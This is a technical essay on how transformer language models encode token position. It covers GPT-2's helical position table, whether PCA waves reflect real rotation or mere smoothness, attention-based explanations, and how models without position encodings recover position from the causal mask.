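The divisor depends on position as well as on the token, so the same token's vector could end up larger at one position than at another. If the token vector e and the position vector p_t are at right angles, then |e + p_t| = √(|e|² + |p_t|²), and if |p_t| is also about the same at every position, the divisor no longer depends on t. In GPT-2, the vectors are nearly at right angles. Gibson found no cosine above 0.15 between a token vector and a position vector, and the highest came from a "glitch token", one that behaves oddly in the model.

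The token vectors also vary little in the directions that the position vectors use most. In GPT-2 small, the leading position directions have most of their weight on only about 40 of the 768 entries, so adding the position vector is similar to attaching a few extra numbers to the token's vector. The separation isn't complete, since the average token vector overlaps with some of the same entries, but a linear probe can still pick out position without much interference from the words, which is useful for every sense of "linear".

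The steady length of p_t is hard to reconcile with sense (a), because movement along a straight axis would change the length unless the climb is small compared with the rest of the vector. The axis may instead bend. GPT-2's leading position components favour a bend, since they all look like sine waves of different frequencies when plotted against t. The "axis" of the helix would then be part of a very slow wave. A linear probe would still predict t well, since half a cosine wave gives an R² of 0.986, but the steps along the axis wouldn't be exactly equal.

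### Beyond the first layer

The table describes the code only at the model's input. To follow it through the layers, one can split the hidden state of the token at position t in text c into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part, pos_t, is the positional mean vector. The context part, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the other three, and it includes most of what is specific to a word in its place.

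Any set of numbers can be split this way, so only the shape of the parts is informative. Across the layers of a range of trained transformers, the position parts form a smooth curve in a few dimensions, often a spiral. The context parts cluster by topic and lie nearly at right angles to the position parts. The separation in GPT-2's input is therefore not just a feature of its embedding table.

Across GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the estimated rank of the position part, meaning the number of directions it needs, is about 9 to 13. The helix has only three dimensions, which are enough for 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's table. The estimated rank can be higher because it includes smaller components that stand out from the noise but add little to the variance. Both numbers are small compared with the hundreds or thousands of dimensions available, so either supports sense (b).

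The models differ more in the size of the position part. Its norm relative to that of the hidden states is about 0.8 in GPT-2 but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding and has no position table. The position part thus has low rank even in models with very different position schemes. Low rank doesn't establish sense (a) or (c), because a curve in ten dimensions can bend in many ways.

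### One curve or fifty features?

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to list the contents of a hidden state. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector as a sum of only a few of them. One autoencoder for the sum of GPT-2 small's token and position vectors has 24,576 features, of which only about 50 depend strongly on position.

Most of these features respond to a stretch of neighbouring positions, rising to a peak and then falling. The autoencoder was trained on only the first 128 positions, so it has far fewer position features than positions. Neighbouring rows are so similar that separate features for each would be nearly identical, and training penalises having several features active at once.

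Principal component analysis finds a curve in three main dimensions, while the dictionary contains dozens of position features. One has to compare the directions of these features to see that they lie along a curve. The number of position features is therefore a poor guide to the number of dimensions, since many directions can fit into a small subspace if they needn't be at right angles. For the same reason, the peaks aren't evidence against sense (b).

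Features learned on one stretch of the table also don't extend further along the curve, so they don't capture whatever fixed step links one row to the next. After position 128, the autoencoder's errors become very large, and features for much earlier positions become active again. This may be partly because a helix returns to similar directions with each turn.

### Learned tables without a helix

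Not all learned position embeddings follow GPT-2's pattern. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) compared the cosine similarity between rows of the learned tables in several model families. The pattern was smooth and periodic in GPT-2 at every size, but results for the other families were mixed.

| Family | Training text | Periodic pattern | Weaker or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web pages | All sizes | None |
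| OPT | General text | 350M | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B |
| Galactica | Academic papers | 125M, 1.3B | 6.7B, where similarity mostly just falls with distance |
| CodeParrot | Python code | 110M, with a different pattern from GPT-2's | 1.5B differs again |

Size doesn't explain the OPT results, because only one model is periodic, and both a smaller model and several larger ones lack the pattern. Luo and Love think the training text has an influence. They also examined models of GPT-2's smallest size trained on neuroscience articles, with the text running forwards, backwards or in a permuted order. In these models, similarity falls weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dips below zero and then returns to zero. They share GPT-2's architecture but lack its loops, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the loops. But these models may also differ from OpenAI's in how long they trained, so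 the comparison can't show that the text is responsible.

The exceptions count against the helix as a general rule, but they are weaker evidence against a smooth code in few dimensions. Rows arranged along half a circle would satisfy sense (b) and come close to sense (a), and their similarity at distance d is cos(πd/T), which only falls as d grows. Similarity can also fall with distance in a table that spreads position over many directions, with each row resembling its neighbours. We can't always distinguish these two arrangements from curves of similarity against distance, so we don't know which senses the larger OPT models satisfy.

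The surrounding design can strongly affect the shape of learned position embeddings. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* describes a 2026 encoder that keeps absolute position in 48 dimensions, separate from the words. Although training could use all 48, two components hold 94.1% of the variance in the learned table. Both vary slowly, with at least 98% of their power in the four lowest frequency bands, which correspond to at most one and a half waves over the whole text. The embeddings therefore form a gentle curve rather than a helix with many turns. This strongly supports sense (b), and a linear probe could make the curve look like a straight line.

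The comparison model adds an ordinary learned table to its token vectors. The table's first two components hold only 23.4% of the variance, and they vary rapidly from one position to the next, with under 0.2% of their power at low frequencies. Both models are encoders, so a model trained to fill in blanks can still learn a simple position code, though using a learned table doesn't guarantee it.

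## Why would position be stored as a helix and not a straight line?

GPT-2's learned position table winds, although a straight line seems the obvious code for position because it is linear in all three senses and needs only one dimension. The attention account attributes the winding to what an attention score can compute from each shape. The by-product account makes fewer assumptions, because almost any smooth sequence of vectors can look like a helix in a plot.

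### A line can only rank tokens by age

Leave out layer normalisation for the moment, and write the hidden state entering the first attention layer as e_i + p_i, a token vector plus a position vector. With M = W_QᵀW_K/√d, the score has four parts, as Halvdansson (2025) sets out in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*:

s_ij = e_iᵀMe_j + e_iᵀMp_j + p_iᵀMe_j + p_iᵀMp_j

Only the last part of the score depends on position alone. For a given i, it is the dot product of p_j with a fixed vector, Mᵀp_i. As j runs through the text, p_j moves along the position curve, and this part of the score is proportional to the projection of p_j onto that vector.

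A line casts a straight shadow. If p_t = p̄ + t·v, then

p_iᵀMp_j = (terms without j) + (α + βi)·j

where α = p̄ᵀMv and β = vᵀMv. The softmax compares the scores of different j for the same i, so the terms without j cancel and only a slope remains. If the slope is positive, position favours the newest token available, which is token i itself, and the weights shrink by the same factor with every step back. With a slope of 0.1, each token gets about 10% less weight than the token after it. If the slope is negative, the oldest token gets the most weight. No choice of M puts the peak k tokens back, because a straight shadow has no peak between its ends.

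Favouring recent tokens is still useful. When β = 0, the slope is the same for every i, and the head has exactly the distance penalty that ALiBi builds in. The Jane Street post at first found no likely use for codes that grow in powers of t. After a reader mentioned ALiBi, an addendum showed that the hockey-puck matrix produces ALiBi's penalty. For example, with p_t = (1, t), a suitable M gives a score of α(j − i). BLOOM used ALiBi, so a preference for recent tokens can be enough. The limit matters for heads that need to attend at a particular distance, such as one that copies information from the previous token.

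A feed-forward layer could remove the limit for later attention layers by turning t into a curve. The first attention layer runs before any feed-forward layer, so any bend in its input has to come from the table or from layer normalisation. The two-layer model with no feed-forward layers also has a helix, which fits this argument.

### A circle can single out a distance

Now let p_t = (cos ωt, sin ωt), and let M be a rotation by the angle ωk multiplied by a strength λ. The position part of the score becomes

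p_iᵀMp_j = λ·cos(ω(i − j − k))

The attention score is highest at j = i − k. The same M works at every i, so a head that has learned to attend k tokens back at one place in the text can do it everywhere. This is the main reason to expect rotation under the attention account.

How well it works depends on the frequency. Take a period of 512 tokens, which gives two turns over GPT-2's 1,024 positions, and set λ = 1. The target's score is 1. The tokens on either side of it score cos(2π/512), which is lower by

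1 − cos(2π/512) ≈ 0.000075

The other three parts of the score vary with the words, and that variation would easily exceed a difference this small. The target's score has to be 1 higher than its neighbours' for it to get e (about 2.7) times their weight, so λ would have to be about 13,300.

The same circle gives a much larger difference if M is rotated by a further quarter turn. The query then points along the tangent to the circle at token i's position, and the score is sin(ω(j − i)). Next to token i, each step back now lowers the score by

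sin(2π/512) ≈ 0.012

which is about 160 times as much. A cosine is flat at its peak and steepest a quarter turn away, so a small movement along the circle hardly changes the first score but changes the second a good deal. A strength of about 81 is enough for the factor of e between neighbours. The GPT-2 heads that attend to nearby tokens do appear to read position along the tangent.

Reading along the tangent has two drawbacks. Close to token i, the circle behaves like a straight line, so token i itself gets the highest score, and a head that needs the previous token must lower the current token's score in some other way. The sine also rises again further back, and with a period of 512 it reaches its maximum 384 tokens before token i. A helix can correct this second problem because it also climbs along an axis. If the axis lowers the score by at least a further 0.0027 for each token of distance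 back, no earlier token outscores the current one.

The table compares several codes whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, read with weights of about unit size.

| Code over 1,024 positions | Target's lead over its neighbours when the head points k tokens back | Change per token when the head favours recent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Line | no peak possible | 0.0020 |
| Parabola | 0.0000038 | 0.0020 |
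| Circle, period 512 | 0.000075 | 0.012 |
| Circle, period 8 | 0.29 | 0.71 at first, but the pattern repeats every 8 tokens |

The last row fits poorly with the simplest form of the attention argument. If the main purpose of rotation were to find a token at an exact distance, a period of 8 would do it almost 4,000 times better than a period of 512. The original sinusoids and rotary encoding both include waves this fast. The leading directions of GPT-2's table turn slowly, which suits a broad preference for a region of text or a gradual preference for recent tokens. Faster waves may exist in the smaller components, or among the first 100 or so rows, which lie further apart. But the prominent helix turns too slowly to focus attention sharply on a single token unless the weights are very large.

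### Any bend allows a peak

A circle isn't the only curve that lets attention look k tokens back. Let p_t = (1, t, t²). The score

−(i − j − k)² = −i² − j² − k² + 2ij + 2ik − 2jk

has its peak at j = i − k, and every term on the right is a product of one entry from p_i and one from p_j, so a fixed M can compute it. The parabola also satisfies sense (c), since one fixed matrix takes (1, t, t²) to (1, t + 1, t² + 2t + 1).

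Its last entry grows too large, reaching a million by position 1,000. Shrinking the coordinates to run from −1 to 1 fixes this, but then the target leads its neighbours by only 0.0000038, about a twentieth of the lead the slow circle gives.

With an exact shift map, a position code that stays bounded in text of any length and doesn't fade must be a sum of sinusoids, plus perhaps a constant. The code at position t is e^{tG}p_0, and each part of it is an exponential, a sinusoid, a power of t, or a product of these. Growing exponentials and powers of t have no bound. Shrinking exponentials stay bounded as t increases, but they fade. A component that loses 1% per token has 0.004% of its size left after 1,000 tokens.

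A helix keeps growing in a straight line along its axis, so training can't strictly require a code that stays bounded. A table of 1,024 rows limits this growth anyway, and large vectors are a disadvantage rather than an impossibility. The growth is also useful because it separates positions that are a full turn apart, which a circle would give the same vector.

Attention can peak at a single position if the curve bends away from its tangent, as half a circle does, because a suitable query can then favour a point in the middle of the curve. The code needs a fixed shift map only when the same M has to work at every position i with the same k. The attention argument is therefore a stronger explanation for the bend than for the helix.

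### Layer normalisation and limited room

Layer normalisation gives a more general reason to avoid a long straight line. Suppose a token vector has length E, and position is stored at right angles to it as a distance ct along a line. Apart from a constant factor, normalisation divides everything by √(E² + c²t²), so the position coordinate becomes

ct / √(E² + c²t²)

Near t = 0, the steps between successive positions are almost equal. At ct = E, a step is only 35% of its original size, and the word's part of the vector has shrunk to 71%. At ct = 3E, these figures fall to 3% and 32%. Late positions therefore crowd together, and the attention layer receives the same word at a different scale depending on its position. If the hidden state contained only a line through the origin, normalisation would reduce all positions on the same side of the origin to a single point.

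A circle around the origin avoids both problems, because every position vector has the same length. Gibson, who linked GPT-2's steady row lengths to normalisation, suggests that the same pressure applies to any position code a newer model builds in its hidden states. The argument gives a reason for steady lengths, but it doesn't by itself explain why the code would rotate at a constant speed.

Normalisation also weakens the case against the line. If the hidden states share a constant part at right angles to the line, normalisation bends the line into an arc of up to half a circle. Attention can peak partway along this arc, so it isn't limited to ranking tokens by age, as it is without normalisation. But the steps along the arc are unequal, so a head couldn't use one M to look exactly k tokens back from every position.

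If no position vector can be longer than 1, then 1,024 evenly spaced points on a straight line are at most 0.002 apart. On a circle with two turns they are 0.012 apart, about six times as far, and four turns double that distance. Neighbouring positions are easier to tell apart on a curve that fits more length into the same space. The second turn of a circle would overlap the first, so the curve also has to move steadily out of the circle's plane, which makes it a helix.

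A reply under *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* offers a related intuition, though not a derivation. A straight line puts all the information about position in the vector's magnitude, whereas a helix puts some in its magnitude and some in its rotation. The reply suggests that transformers can use rotations in nearly separate subspaces more easily than magnitudes and translations. A matrix alone can rotate a vector, but it can add a constant to it only if the vector already has a constant entry. However, GPT-2's hidden states do have constant parts that could be used for this.

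### Smooth sequences look like waves

Principal component analysis, the method that revealed the helix, tends to produce waves from sequences that contain none. This calls into question the assumption behind the arguments so far, that the helix is there because attention benefits from it. The effect is a known problem in neuroscience, where Shinn (2023) named it "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that the components oscillate when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the data contain shifted copies of a signal. They add that plots of high-variance components against each other often have shapes that seem meaningful, and that any such result is "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

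A random walk shows how strong the effect is. A walk of 1,023 steps through a high-dimensional space, each in a new random direction, has no period and no preferred direction. Yet its nth principal component is close to cos(πnt/T), where T is the length of the walk, and accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the variance. The first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7%, or 83% together. In GPT-2 small, three components account for about 90%.

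Someone who expected a helix could also easily see one in the plot. The first component would move steadily along an axis, while the second and third would trace a little more than one loop around it.

The waves appear because principal component analysis depends only on the dot products between centred rows. When those dot products depend mainly on the distance between positions, shifting every position by one hardly changes them. A sine wave shifted by one step is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so waves are natural components of any table with this symmetry, apart from corrections at the two ends.

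Smoothness also limits the number of dimensions. Treat t as continuous, subtract the average row, and write each coordinate of the table as a sum of waves cos(πnt/T). A wave with amplitude a contributes a²/2 to the variance and (a²/2)·(πn/T)² to the mean squared step between neighbouring rows. Fast waves therefore make the steps large. If S is the root-mean-square step, then

variance outside the first r waves ≤ (S·T / (π(r + 1)))²

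Suppose the rows lie at a typical distance of 1 from their average, and neighbours are typically 0.01 apart. With T = 1,024, at least 89% of the variance must then lie in the first nine waves. This result requires no assumptions about attention, language or the output layer. It implies that position occupies a small subspace, which is sense (b), and that the frequencies are low, which is hard to explain with the attention argument.

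We still need to explain why the table of position vectors is smooth and why its rows differ at all. A table with the same vector in every row would be perfectly smooth, but it couldn't distinguish positions. Something in training has to push positions apart while neighbours stay close.

Kamai, Bronstein and Perets (2026), in *Inducing Fourier Geometry*, deliberately built this combination into a network that represents stars. They combined data from six astronomical surveys and penalized the network for giving different vectors to stars with similar temperature and surface gravity. Another term in the training objective kept the vectors from collapsing to a point. Waves of increasing frequency appeared along the temperature axis, although nothing specified them. A function of distance could explain 92% of the variation in the dot products, up from 63%. When they shuffled the temperatures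 and gravities among the stars and retrained, it could explain only 39%.

So waves need a sensible notion of which items are neighbours and a reason for the items to spread out, but they don't need attention or a task that involves rotation. In a language model, attention could supply both requirements. A head that has to treat nearby and distant tokens differently pushes distant rows apart, and a head whose attention changes gradually with distance leaves neighbouring rows similar. The smoothness and attention arguments can then both be right, since the first explains the shape and the second explains why the table varies.

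### Can symmetry in the text explain it?

The pattern may also come from the text itself. Karkada and colleagues start from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that training word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, with no attention) approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix M*. Each entry of M* measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, M* has the same symmetry as a calendar, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. The month embeddings then form a circle.

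Historical years don't wrap round, and this changes the result. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap between two years, Karkada and colleagues derive a separate frequency for each component. The variance of a component with frequency k is proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

where σ is the range of the fall-off. At high frequencies this shrinks as 1/k², just as in a random walk. The resulting curve is an open, rippled arc.

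The geometry is surprisingly hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months (leaving out "May", which has other meanings) from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so the months' relations to the rest of the vocabulary are enough to recover their circular order. A handful of strongly seasonal words restored the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

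*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts to any group of symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, the 24 major and minor chords co-occur in a pattern that changes little when all of them are transposed or inverted. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix, and the geometry predicted from it matches the chord embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98. For objects in the night sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation of a sphere. The predicted patterns, called spherical harmonics, appear in five of the seven language models examined.

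Neither result applies directly to token position, which neither team tested. The theorems concern word vectors, and no word stands for a position, so there are no counts of how often positions 137 and 138 occur together. If one counted positions as words, every full-length passage would contain each position exactly once, so any dependence on distance would come from the size of the counting window and not from language.

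There is a looser way to carry the idea over. In ordinary text, how much one token helps to predict another depends mostly on the distance between them, not on whether they stand at positions 10 and 15 or at 510 and 515. Suppose, then, that the best position part of the score is some function C(i − j). Training has to find a table and a matrix M with

p_iᵀMp_j ≈ C(i − j)

Except at the ends, the best low-dimensional approximation uses the strongest waves in C. The mathematics is much like that of the word embeddings, but C describes the distances at which attention is useful rather than how often words occur together. The symmetry comes from the text, but it shapes the table only because attention has to use it, so this version belongs to the attention account at least as much as to the by-product account.

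It also makes a rotation possible on a line with two ends. If C mostly decays with distance, the strongest waves are slow, and their variances fall gradually from one wave to the next. If C rises and falls with a definite period, one frequency dominates, and the sine and cosine at that frequency form a circle. Which kind of C suits GPT-2's heads has to be measured.

Text statistics alone can't determine the shape of the position code. Karkada and colleagues argue that the geometry of word representations is largely independent of task and architecture, but position tables vary more. BERT and GPT-2 both learned from English prose, yet their tables differ greatly, and Wang and Chen found that batch size changes an encoder's table. A theory of position has to account for how the model uses its table and how long it trains.

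### When smoothness fails

Transformers trained to add numbers show that data do matter. In these models, the positional mean vectors no longer form a smooth curve.

The format of the task suggests why. If every problem is written in the form 347+582=929, with one token per character, the third token is always a units digit and the fourth is always a plus sign, so these neighbouring positions have completely different uses. The units digit of the answer, at position 11, depends on positions 3 and 7 and hardly at all on the plus sign at position 4. In a novel or a web page, by contrast, positions 137 and 138 play almost the same role.

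The code is therefore smooth when neighbouring positions are alike in the data, not because the transformer's architecture or gradient descent makes every code smooth. But the experiment gives little evidence of how the data have this effect, because addition changes both the statistics of the text and the distances over which attention has to work. The data version of the by-product account and the attention account therefore both predict that the smooth curve should break up.

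### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check is to compare the frequencies of the components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same doubt about a helix in a network trained on properties of atomic nuclei. According to the paper, phantom oscillations give each component a different frequency, and the lower-frequency components explain more of the variance. A true rotation has two components with the same frequency and similar variances, a quarter turn apart.

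The leading components of GPT-2's table look like waves of different frequencies, which matches the phantom signature. But the similarity between the table's rows falls and then rises again with distance, whereas in a random walk the dot products between centred rows only fall. So one or a few frequencies seem to be stronger in GPT-2 than smoothness alone would explain. The Stanford models, whose curves have more loops, also fit a random walk poorly. There is much less reason to look for an explanation beyond smoothness in OPT models without the periodic pattern, or for the gentle curve in the 2026 encoder that keeps position separate from the words.

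Another test is to look at the raw entries of the table without principal component analysis. The entries of a random walk wander without repeating, but many of GPT-2's entries look like sine waves, which is evidence that the waves aren't just a product of the method. The evidence would be stronger if someone had counted how many entries share a period much shorter than the whole passage, because any table dominated by three slow components will have entries that look roughly like slow waves.

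Halvdansson plotted the raw entries of a 256-position table from an 89-million-parameter model trained on a collection of simple stories. The entries were far noisier than the original sinusoids, and drift or regularity was hard to see by eye. But averaged over all dimensions, the entries at neighbouring positions were clearly correlated, so the table is smooth to some degree.

The post also shows why similarity that falls slowly with distance is weak evidence for anything beyond smoothness. For vectors of length 1,

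|p_s − p_t|² = 2(1 − p_s·p_t)

so a high dot product between neighbours is the same fact as a small distance between them. The Toeplitz pattern that Wennberg and Henter measured (equal dot products at equal distances) is a stricter condition. But Kamai and colleagues caution that even a good Toeplitz fit doesn't rule out a pattern that varies along the axis.

Studies of words often use shuffled controls. Storan and colleagues' predictions, for example, match the embeddings of the months with an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffle the labels. For position, shuffling the rows of a finished table would be too easy a test, because it would destroy the order in a random walk as well as in a helix. Passing it would show only that the table is smooth. A fairer test would be whether GPT-2's table repeats more regularly than many random curves with the same average step between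 neighbours.

Shuffling before training, as in the star experiment, is more informative. The closest test of this for position comes from Luo and Love's neuroscience models, one of which was trained on permuted text. But the models trained on unpermuted text also lack GPT-2's loops, so we can't tell from them whether permuting the text would remove the loops.

Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to a network's vectors for the number of protons or neutrons, then varied the helix's dimensions to see how the network's predictions of binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, would change. Lengthening the axis shifted the predictions by a constant, and widening the radius sharpened the arcs in them. One could do the same with GPT-2's table, changing the radius and axis length separately and measuring which attention heads lose their patterns. That would show which parts of the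 helix the model uses, but not why training produced them.

Retraining models on altered text would test what gives the position tables their shape. One could generate sequences in which each token depends only on the token exactly k places back, train otherwise identical models with different values of k, and compare their tables. Another model could be trained on a task that needs only a broad average of recent tokens. If attention sets the shape, the first task should produce waves fast enough to separate neighbouring positions, and the second should produce slow waves. If smoothness alone is responsible, slow waves should dominate in both cases. The addition models are a step in this direction, but no published experiment seems to have varied the useful distance while keeping everything else about the text the same.

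## How does a model with no position encoding come to know position?

GPT-2's helix comes from a trained table of position embeddings, so it doesn't show whether a transformer would develop a position code without one. NoPE models can be used to test this, because any position information in their layers must come from the causal mask, training, or both.

### Small losses and a non-linear probe

Haviv and colleagues compared NoPE models with models that use one of three kinds of position signal, at several model sizes and passage lengths. The table gives some of the perplexities, measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Pile, a large collection of English text.

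| Position signal | Wikipedia, 247M parameters, 512 tokens | Pile, 125M, 1,024 tokens | Pile, 1.3B, 1,024 tokens | Pile, 1.3B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 22.15 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| Learned table | 20.42 | 22.04 | 13.05 | 12.72 |
| Sinusoids | 20.16 | 21.49 | 12.93 | 12.62 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 19.94 | 12.51 | 12.06 |

NoPE is always slightly worse than a learned table, but on the Pile the gap never exceeds 0.15. The 0.55 gap on Wikipedia could be partly due to the random seed, which alone produced differences of up to 0.9 in earlier work on similar models. ALiBi's lead over NoPE is larger. It shrinks from 2.21 to 0.59 as the models grow, but for the largest model it rises from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. The mask seems to substitute well for an absolute position code but less well for a built-in preference for nearby tokens.

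Haviv and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models to predict each token's position, and measured how far the predictions were from the true position. Always guessing the middle of a 1,024-token passage would give an average error of 256 tokens. In the first layer of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers, it could read position more accurately than in the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers its error was about the same as in the model with a learned position table. The predictions became less accurate further into the passage.

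These probes were non-linear, so they leave the form of the code open. Linear classifiers wouldn't fully settle the matter either. Suppose a hidden state contains only x = 1/t, and a classifier gives each candidate position k the score

2x/k − 1/k²

This equals x² − (x − 1/k)², so the score is highest at k = t. Every score is linear in x, yet the classifier recovers the exact position from a code that satisfies neither sense (a) nor sense (c). At position 1,000 the correct position's score is only about 10⁻¹² higher than the next best, so a trained classifier would probably fail there, though it could do very well near the start of a text.

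### Counting by averaging

The simplest way to count position is with a causal head that averages evenly over a marked first token and the unmarked tokens after it, which gives an output of 1/t at position t. The output falls from 0.100 at position 10 to 0.091 at position 11, a drop of about 9%. Between positions 1,000 and 1,001 it falls from 0.00100 to 0.000999, a drop of 0.1%. The absolute difference is about 9,100 times smaller for the second pair than for the first.

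Small errors therefore matter more at later positions. If the first token gets 5% more than its even share of attention, the position implied by the output is about 5% too low. The error is about half a token at position 10 and 48 tokens at position 1,000. Rounding also causes larger errors at later positions. In bfloat16, a common number format for neural networks, 1/t rounds to the same value at every position from 997 to 1,004.

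The proof in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* adds a feed-forward layer after this head to convert 1/t into t. This works because a wide enough layer can approximate any function over a fixed range. Near position 1,000, the layer's output must rise by 1 when its input falls by about 0.000001, so it also magnifies any noise in its input about a millionfold.

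Once t is available, a later attention head at position t can add i − t to the score of the token at position i, the ALiBi-style penalty that any linear code allows. A head that read the reciprocal directly couldn't do this, because for a given query the position part of its score would be proportional to 1/i, which changes a lot over the first few tokens and hardly at all near position 1,000. A head that needs the same slope everywhere is therefore better served by t than by 1/t, so the attention account could explain a linear form that the mask doesn't supply.

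The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The same paper also compared the attention patterns of trained models with about 107 million parameters, using a dataset of simple commands. The patterns in NoPE models were most like those in models with T5's relative encoding, which adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance between the tokens. They were least like those in models with sinusoids or rotary encoding. But the comparison kept only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one shared pattern could make two layers look alike. Similar attention patterns also don't show that the hidden state contains t, because a head can prefer nearby tokens without it.

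### Position in an untrained network

Counting with a marked token requires particular weights, but position can be read even from a network with random weights. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* tested a network with random, frozen weights on random vectors instead of words. In sequences of length 512, a two-layer non-linear probe still predicted position with an average error below 128, the error from always guessing the middle. The error fell as the network got deeper.

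With typical starting weights, the attention scores are so small that every head attends almost evenly to the tokens available to it, so its output at position t is close to an average of t vectors. The average of t independent random vectors has 1/t of the variance of a single one, so later tokens receive a smaller contribution from attention. In this set-up, each entry of the first layer's attention output has a variance of about 0.094/t.

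Layer normalisation might seem to erase this signal, because it rescales every vector to a standard size. But the residual stream also contains the token's own vector, whose variance of 0.0004 per entry doesn't depend on position. The token's own share of the total variance is therefore

0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.094/t) ≈ t / (t + 236)

This is 4% at position 10 and 68% at position 500. Normalisation rescales both parts by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

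This cue also becomes less precise at later positions. Even if all 768 entries of a vector were independent, an estimate of their variance from that one vector would typically be off by about 5%, which corresponds to half a token at position 10 but about 25 tokens at position 500. The paper similarly attributes the imprecise guesses of Haviv and colleagues' probe at late positions to the flattening of the variance curve.

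No linear probe can predict position t from the hidden state after the first attention layer better than a constant guess. Reversing the sign of every input vector leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two reversed vectors, but it reverses the values and therefore the layer's output. Since the random inputs are equally likely to have either sign, the average hidden state after this layer is zero at every position, which leaves a linear probe nothing to use. The position information is in the relative size of two parts of the vector, which a linear map can't measure.

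Feed-forward layers break this symmetry, because they treat positive and negative numbers differently, so deeper layers could convert some of the signal into a fixed direction. Real text offers a simpler route when every passage begins with the same special token. Let v₀ be that token's value and v̄ the average value of all the others. With even attention, the average output at position t is

v̄ + (v₀ − v̄)/t

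The positional mean vectors now lie along a single direction, v₀ − v̄, with spacing that follows the reciprocal. This fits sense (b) because the vectors occupy one small subspace, though the steps between them are unequal.

In a trained NoPE model, the lowest layer still attended almost evenly and its output still shrank with position, but the higher layers departed from the theory.

### Neighbours that resemble each other

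Averaging also makes neighbouring tokens similar. The averages at positions 10 and 11 have ten tokens in common, whereas those at positions 10 and 20 differ by ten. If the token vectors are of equal length and at right angles, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions j and i, with j the earlier, is

√(j/i)

The similarity between the codes for positions 10 and 11 is 0.953, and for positions 1,000 and 1,001 it is 0.9995. Similarity depends only on the ratio of the two positions, so positions 10 and 20 are exactly as similar as positions 1,000 and 2,000. The code is therefore evenly spaced in the logarithm of position.

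*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* tested for the pattern in small six-layer models on tasks such as addition and reversing a string of digits. Its score is the share of comparisons in which the nearer of two tokens has the more similar vector, so a random arrangement scores about 0.5. Before any attention layer, the token vectors scored 0.47 to 0.58. After one attention layer, the untrained models scored 0.97 to 0.99 and the trained ones 0.80 to 0.95. The trained models' scores peaked in the second or third layer and fell to between 0.76 and 0.85 in the last.

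The strings had at most about 22 characters, and over that range √(j/i) still changes noticeably from one token to the next. The pattern's direction also varies between texts, because each average is taken over the tokens in its own text, so a probe with fixed weights can't read position from both of two different texts. Attention can use the pattern more easily because it compares tokens within one text. If the query and key matrices are similar, tokens with similar vectors get high scores, so attention favours nearby tokens without any vector containing t.

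The paper also found that a probe did badly when given only the raw hidden states of an untrained model, and concluded that such models contain no absolute position information. The inputs were different from those in the experiment with random vectors, whose result appears to contradict this one. The probe was trained on strings made of five digits and tested on strings made of the other five, so it couldn't rely on anything specific to the digits it had seen.

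Repetition also weakens the shrinking effect. If every token is one of five equally likely digits with vectors at right angles, the squared length of the average is 0.2 + 0.8/t. This falls by a quarter between positions 8 and 32, compared with three quarters for independent vectors. Ordinary text lies in between, because common words recur but most of the vocabulary doesn't.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that a NoPE model fed the same token repeatedly has identical hidden states at every position, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are. The model can therefore use the mask to determine position only when the tokens differ or at least one of them is marked.

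These cues disappear without the causal mask. If a text has L tokens, each token in an unmasked model averages over all L of them. At every position, a marked token gets a weight of 1/L, the variance shrinks by the same factor, and the average contains the same terms. These values depend on the length of the text but not on a token's place in it, which is why Haviv and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank model failed without a position signal. The similarity study also tested an unmasked model, which needed a learned position table to train at all, and found no sign of the pattern.

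### Readable is not the same as easy to learn from

A position encoding can still help even if the mask supplies position from the start. Gelberg and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, and the NoPE model had a higher loss than the rotary one throughout training. This doesn't contradict the near-ties that Haviv and colleagues found, because they tested NoPE against learned tables and sinusoids, not against rotary encoding.

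Gelberg and colleagues trace the problem to the even attention of an untrained network. Token vectors start small and close together, so all the keys are nearly the same and a head attends evenly whatever its query. Averaging then keeps the hidden states close together in the next layer. They prove that this limits both how strongly a head can favour particular positions and how quickly early training can strengthen that preference. Rotary encoding avoids the limit because it rotates identical keys by different angles, so distance affects the attention score even when the tokens are the same.

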